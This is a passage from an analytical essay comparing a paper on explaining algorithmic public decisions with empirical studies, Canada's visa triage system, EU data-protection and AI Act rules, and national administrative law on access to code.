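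When politicians decide against the recommendations of a mini-public, a small group of ordinary citizens who discuss an issue, the public has a specific reason to feel ignored. Earlier studies had found that such decisions can damage legitimacy. In *Decision Acceptance in Times of Participatory Political Decision-Making* (*European Journal of Political Research*, 2025), Goovaerts, De Fine Licht and Marien expected that politicians could limit the damage by showing that they had considered the recommendations and explaining why they did something else. To test this, they designed two survey experiments in Belgium, on climate and safety policy, and registered their plans in advance.

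The Belgian design is a demanding test of stated reasons because people can compare the politicians' explanation with a competing recommendation from fellow citizens. Someone who gets a refusal letter from an agency normally has nothing to compare it with, which may make the letter easier to accept for a reason that has little to do with its quality.

### When the decision involves AI

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested a similar contrast on decisions made with algorithms. The scenarios were a refused visa application, where the official has little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official has more. The experiment distinguished accessibility, whether outsiders can examine the algorithm, from explainability, whether people can learn why it produced its result. Explainability increased trust more than accessibility did, and some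 of the benefit extended to the human official.

This experiment is much better evidence for the AI paper than a school meeting is, since it concerns the same choice and the same kind of decision-maker. But the effects differed between the visa and fraud cases, which is a reason not to treat the choice as settled. The experiment also measured trust rather than perceived legitimacy, and a person may come to trust an algorithm more while still thinking that no algorithm should decide who is a fraud suspect.

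Canada's government is fairly open about the model in its visa system but vague in its letters to applicants. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared official documents about the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The immigration department uses the system to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. The system can automatically approve an applicant's eligibility in some routine cases. Only officers can refuse applications, and they don't see the system's rules or its analysis of the case.

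The department has disclosed quite a lot by the standards of public-sector AI. It published an impact assessment and a review by Canada's National Research Council. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. When the reviewers recommended trying more complex models, the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. But the impact assessment gives little detail about which facts the system uses. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer, and many of the supporting documents are not public.

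Applicants got little from this. Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five forums on immigration to Canada and focused on the roughly 5% that were about temporary visas. The people who wrote these posts rarely discussed the algorithm. They wanted to know how much money was enough, whether owning property would help, and whether a US visa would speed up the process.

One post described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for his stay. The refusal letter cited the relevant paragraph of the regulations and said that his assets and financial situation were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The poster asked whether 1,500 dollars was not enough for four hours.

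The letter gives a reason in fairly plain language and names the rule. But unlike the bank customer in the AI paper's example, the applicant isn't told how much would have been enough. The Canadian letters are therefore a poor version of what de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht recommend, so the case can't refute their recommendation. It does suggest that their default may lead to letters like these in a busy office, where a standard sentence is the quickest way to give a reason. Lawyers had already complained about generic refusals written with the help of Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that summarises visa files for officers and that the department says is not AI.

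Das and colleagues did not measure perceived legitimacy, and people who ask for help on Reddit are not a random sample of applicants. Many of the posts about refusals asked what the decision meant and did not dispute the government's right to make it. This could mean that vague letters harm legitimacy less than one might fear, or that people who intend to apply again find advice more useful than protest.

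The case also weakens the AI paper's argument that a system people understand is easier to game. The Canadian applicants did not understand the criteria but still tried to meet them by swapping theories about what officers like to see. Das and colleagues suggest that such guesswork may encourage applicants to misrepresent their circumstances, which would give officers more to check and make everyone wait longer.

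The algorithm probably affects applicants most through waiting times, which are hard to fit into a scheme built on explaining decisions. The system speeds up routine cases, while cases it marks as complex take longer. In the posts, people described missing a parent's help during a pregnancy or worrying that a job offer would expire. One said that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. An applicant in the slow queue has not been refused and gets no letter. If she asked the officer who eventually handles her file why it took so long, the officer would not know how the system had sorted it.

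## How the position compares with European law on automated decisions

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht published their paper in 2020, four years before the European Union adopted its AI Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applied, and scholars were arguing about whether it gave people a right to have automated decisions explained. Sandra Wachter and colleagues were central to that argument, but de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht cite their 2017 work only on black boxes and ways of explaining a decision, and the two take no side on what the law requires. Jenny de Fine Licht does not appear to have commented on either law since, so any comparison with her position has to be inferred from the paper.

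European law is closer to the paper's default than to full transparency, because it mostly entitles the affected person to reasons and lets overseers see the technical detail. But the law gives people reasons mainly so that they can challenge a decision, while the paper recommends them because they may lead people to accept it.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Articles 13 to 15 entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to provide this information unprompted around the time it obtains someone's data, usually before it has decided anything. Article 15 also lets a person ask for it afterwards.

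None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. That phrase appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR required only a general description of how a system works. If they were right, an agency could send every applicant the same description. Their opponents replied that information is hardly meaningful if it doesn't help a person contest the decision about her.

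The EU Court of Justice has since settled much of this in two cases about credit scores. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the customer could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would not have to explain it.

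Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The Court held that Article 15 entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not suffice, since neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the credit agency believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would decide how much she could see.

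This ruling closely matches the position in the AI paper. An official who showed a claimant a decision forest on a screen would fail the Court's test. Telling a customer that she is 100 kronor short of the required collateral, as a clerk might, would largely meet it.

European law differs from the position in two ways, though. The words "actually applied" rule out explanations that hide the real reason for a decision. A letter that blamed an applicant's debts when her religion had made the difference would be unlawful, even if she was satisfied with it. The Court also requires only an explanation in the strict sense. A bank must tell the customer how it used her data, but it need not justify the collateral rule. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht would have the clerk also justify the rule.

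In *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, Smith (2025) accepts that the courts have affirmed the right but doubts that it will do much in practice, partly because it covers only decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects. The AI paper expects that an official will usually make the formal decision on a system's advice. After SCHUFA, an agency can't avoid the GDPR just by having an official sign off on the score. But if the official really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision probably falls outside Article 22, and the applicant may have no right to learn how the system reached its advice.

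### What the AI Act requires and when

The AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. If a benefits agency buys such a system from a software firm, Article 13 requires the firm to make the system transparent enough for officials to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and known limitations. Article 49 requires the firm to register the system in an EU database, and the agency to register its use of the system. The public can read most of the database, but not the entries on policing, migration and asylum.

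Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a claimant who believes a decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. She does not have to show the decision was fully automated. Market surveillance authorities, the regulators, can see more than she can, including the technical documentation, the training data and, if these are not enough, the source code.

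Very little of this helps a claimant in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the central rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Legislators blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. By October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

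Article 13 is among the postponed rules. Articles 49 and 86 are not, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But both depend on whether a system is high-risk, and the rules that determine this are also postponed. It is therefore doubtful that a claimant could enforce Article 86 today. She may have to wait much longer if the agency already has its system, because the Omnibus gives public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then.

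Some other transparency duties did start in August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, covers the duties for systems that interact with users, generate content or detect people's emotions. These duties apply whether or not the system is high-risk. A claimant may therefore have a right to know that she is chatting with a machine before she has an enforceable right under the Act to know why it advised against her claim.

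| Duty | Who gets the information | Closest match in the AI paper | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected by an automated decision | Transparency in rationale | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The agency that uses the system | Some transparency in process, but only for the agency | Starts in December 2027 for uses such as benefits |
| AI Act, Article 49 | Mostly the general public | A thin form of transparency in rationale | In force on paper, with doubtful effect |
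| AI Act, Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Transparency in process, for overseers only | In force on paper, with doubtful effect on high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision | Transparency in rationale | In force on paper, with doubtful effect |

This division of information would probably suit de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, but in other respects they ask for more than the Act does. They want agencies to give the public reasons in all three phases, so a council would have to defend the aims it set and the error rate it accepted as well as each refusal. The Act gives the public much less information about those earlier choices. A database entry describes what a system is for and roughly how it works, but not why a council ranked one aim above another.

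The Omnibus also removed a requirement for firms to explain in the database why they consider a system low-risk, which is a step backwards by the paper's standard. A firm must register a system used in a high-risk area even if it decides that the system poses little risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The original Act required a short summary of the grounds for that decision. The European Union dropped the summary to reduce paperwork, but the firm must still document its assessment, and authorities can ask to see it.

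### A licence refused without reasons

Administrative law often gives people stronger rights to reasons than either of these laws, and those rights don't depend on whether a system is high-risk. In 2026 the *Italian Journal of Public Law* published a hypothetical case with answers from lawyers in several legal systems. In the case, Ms Tramp applies to a local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program advises against granting it. The authority refuses the licence, saying that it "would be contrary to the public interest", gives no further reason and doesn't let her see the program.

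Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 2*, discuss the law in Austria and China, and other contributors cover Estonia, France and the EU. Zußner considers the refusal of Ms Tramp's application unlawful in Austria, but not because she hasn't seen the source code. The authority must clearly explain to her the factors that led to the refusal, which it can do without showing her the code. She can see the code only if it is in the case file. The court hearing her appeal must assess her application afresh and give adequate reasons of its own.

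Austrian law thus draws much the same line as the AI paper. It also has a useful safeguard against reasons given only for show. The authority may put forward new arguments in court, but it can't fix the original decision by supplying the missing reasons later. An agency that lets a program decide and writes the justification only after someone complains will lose on this point, even if the justification is good.

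Leonardo Parona, who gives the answer for EU law, reaches a similar result. EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions under Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They need not set out every detail, but merely citing an AI program's unintelligible opinion would not meet even that modest standard. Parona doubts that Article 86 of the AI Act would help Ms Tramp, because a program that assesses kiosk licences is probably not high-risk. The Omnibus supports that reading, since its preamble gives tools that score applications for permits and licences as an example of "other AI systems" in which bias can shut people out of public services.

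Parona is less sure about access to the program. The EU's rules on public access cover "documents", and the Court has not decided whether an AI program is one. If it is, an institution would need a specific reason to withhold it. The Court might order access to the program, or only an explanation of its structure and logic.

France and Estonia go further than Austria. French law counts the source code that public bodies use to make decisions as an administrative document, so people have a general right to ask for it. An authority must also tell people when it has used an algorithm to decide about them and, on request, explain the algorithm's rules and main features. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf expects that in Estonia the code for a project like this would already be online in the government's public repository, so Ms Tramp would not have to ask for it.

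European law has no single rule on source code. The French and Estonian rules also show that an agency can provide both code and reasons. The risks of overload and suspicion raised in the AI paper would then apply only if publishing the code made the reasons harder to find or less credible. Ms Tramp could read her letter and ignore the code, while a programmer who had seen several odd refusals could inspect it. None of the contributors has evidence on whether these rules make the French or the Estonians more or less willing to accept automated decisions.

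An Estonian dispute shows what courts can do when they know how a system works. Forest owners notify the state before they fell trees, and an automated system checks the notifications. In 2022, people complained that the system had let through cases that needed a full procedure. The Tallinn Administrative Court examined how the system worked and found that it could not exercise discretion, because it only checked notifications against fixed rules and passed the problematic ones to an official. The court therefore rejected the complaints, but added that it would have upheld them if the system had failed to pass on a case that needed an official. A letter to a forest owner could not have settled this, because the question was which cases the system sent to an official.

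### Accepting a decision and challenging it

Parona thinks the EU Court would reject reasons that an authority produced only after the applicant had sued. On this view, one of the main purposes of reasons is to help people judge whether a decision is invalid and whether to take it to court. Similarly, the Court linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest the decision in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

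This can lead to a different view of what makes a good letter. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people a housing benefit because its system counted their rent deposits as savings. A warm letter about limited budgets and fairness to others might persuade 95 of them to accept the refusal. A blunt letter listing the savings figure might anger most of them, but they would see the mistake and appeal. The warm letter is better at winning acceptance, but it fails in law because the claimants cannot tell from it that they have a case.

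De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht would not defend the warm letter, because it hides the grounds of the decision. But an agency that judged its letters by how many people accepted them would gradually tend to write more like it. A legal duty to disclose the decisive facts limits that tendency, which is a good reason to combine the paper's advice with the law.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, thinks that the two aims can support each other. Abiri argues that lawmakers should make perceived legitimacy an explicit goal of AI regulation, since people may resist even a safe and accurate system if they don't think it has a right to govern them. Abiri also wants institutions that the public already recognises to set the rules, agencies to give reasons in a familiar form, and anyone affected to have access to an impartial review with published timelines and the power to correct the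 rule as well as the individual result. Abiri draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept even adverse decisions if they think the procedure was fair.

If Abiri is right that rights of appeal help make people accept decisions, the paper and the law differ less than they seem to. They still differ, because an appeal body that only seemed impartial might win just as much acceptance as one that was. Abiri would also accept general statements of a system's principles, short letters giving reasons and a chance of review where individual explanations are not feasible. After Dun & Bradstreet Austria, general principles would not be enough for someone who faces a fully automated decision.

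### The case for disclosing more

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada think that European legislators have moved too far towards explanation. They cite de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht as an example of a wider tendency among scholars to play down disclosure. They wrote while the AI Act was still a draft, so some of their complaints are out of date, but their main argument doesn't depend on the details of the Act.

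They contrast disclosure, which lets outsiders see for themselves, with communication, in which an institution describes something it keeps hidden. Transparency in rationale is communication in this sense. The institution chooses what to tell people, how to phrase it and when. Their example is the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw information and argued that transparency also meant structuring information so the public could understand it. The bank's point about clarity was reasonable, but its approach also left it in control of what outsiders learned.

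The technology increases this control. Software that explains a complex model is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The second model may rely on different factors from the first, and two explanation methods can identify different factors for the same decision. A firm that sells both the system and its explanations can choose the method that makes its product look best. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada cite experiments in which researchers built explanations that hid a model's bias from auditors.

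They also use the AI paper's comparison with fire alarms, but to argue for disclosure. In their view, journalists, academics and campaigners usually raise the alarm on citizens' behalf, and they need access to the system itself because otherwise they have to reconstruct a secret model from the outside. ProPublica journalists reported racial bias in COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, but computer scientists who tried to reconstruct the tool could not settle whether it was biased.

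In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background as suspect. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. Officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so" and told people who challenged the system that they could not access its inputs. The scandal is evidence against both unexplained and secret decisions, so de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht could cite it too. But individual explanations might not have exposed the disproportionate flagging. Smith argues more generally that a benefits claimant can learn why an agency refused her without learning anything about biased data or a supplier's commercial interests.

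Busuioc, Curtin and Almada would keep explanations, but they also want public authorities to have clear duties to disclose and to buy only from firms that give up secrecy. They want authorities to prefer models simple enough for people to understand directly, which they say perform as well as opaque ones in many public tasks. An authority that must use an opaque model should, in their view, publish the source code. Such openness would also help the authorities themselves. When the Netherlands Court of Auditors asked ministries about algorithms that outside firms ran for them, one minister had no information about an algorithm's quality and referred the auditors to the supplier. An official who lacks that information can't give honest reasons for a decision, even if the law requires them.

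The final AI Act meets some of their objections to the draft. It gives affected people a right to an explanation and a way to complain to the regulators, both of which the draft lacked. Public authorities must also register the high-risk systems they use, whereas the draft required only suppliers to register them. But firms still check most high-risk systems themselves before selling them, and the regulators who can demand the code must keep trade secrets confidential.

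That last rule also matters for de Fine Licht's position, because she relies on experts to examine what the public does not see. A regulator who finds that a benefits model treats one district unfairly can make the agency correct it, but may be unable to publish the details that would let others check the finding. The Act gives independent researchers no comparable right to see the code. The paper's exception for auditors and researchers would therefore go further than the Act, particularly if it also let them publish their findings.
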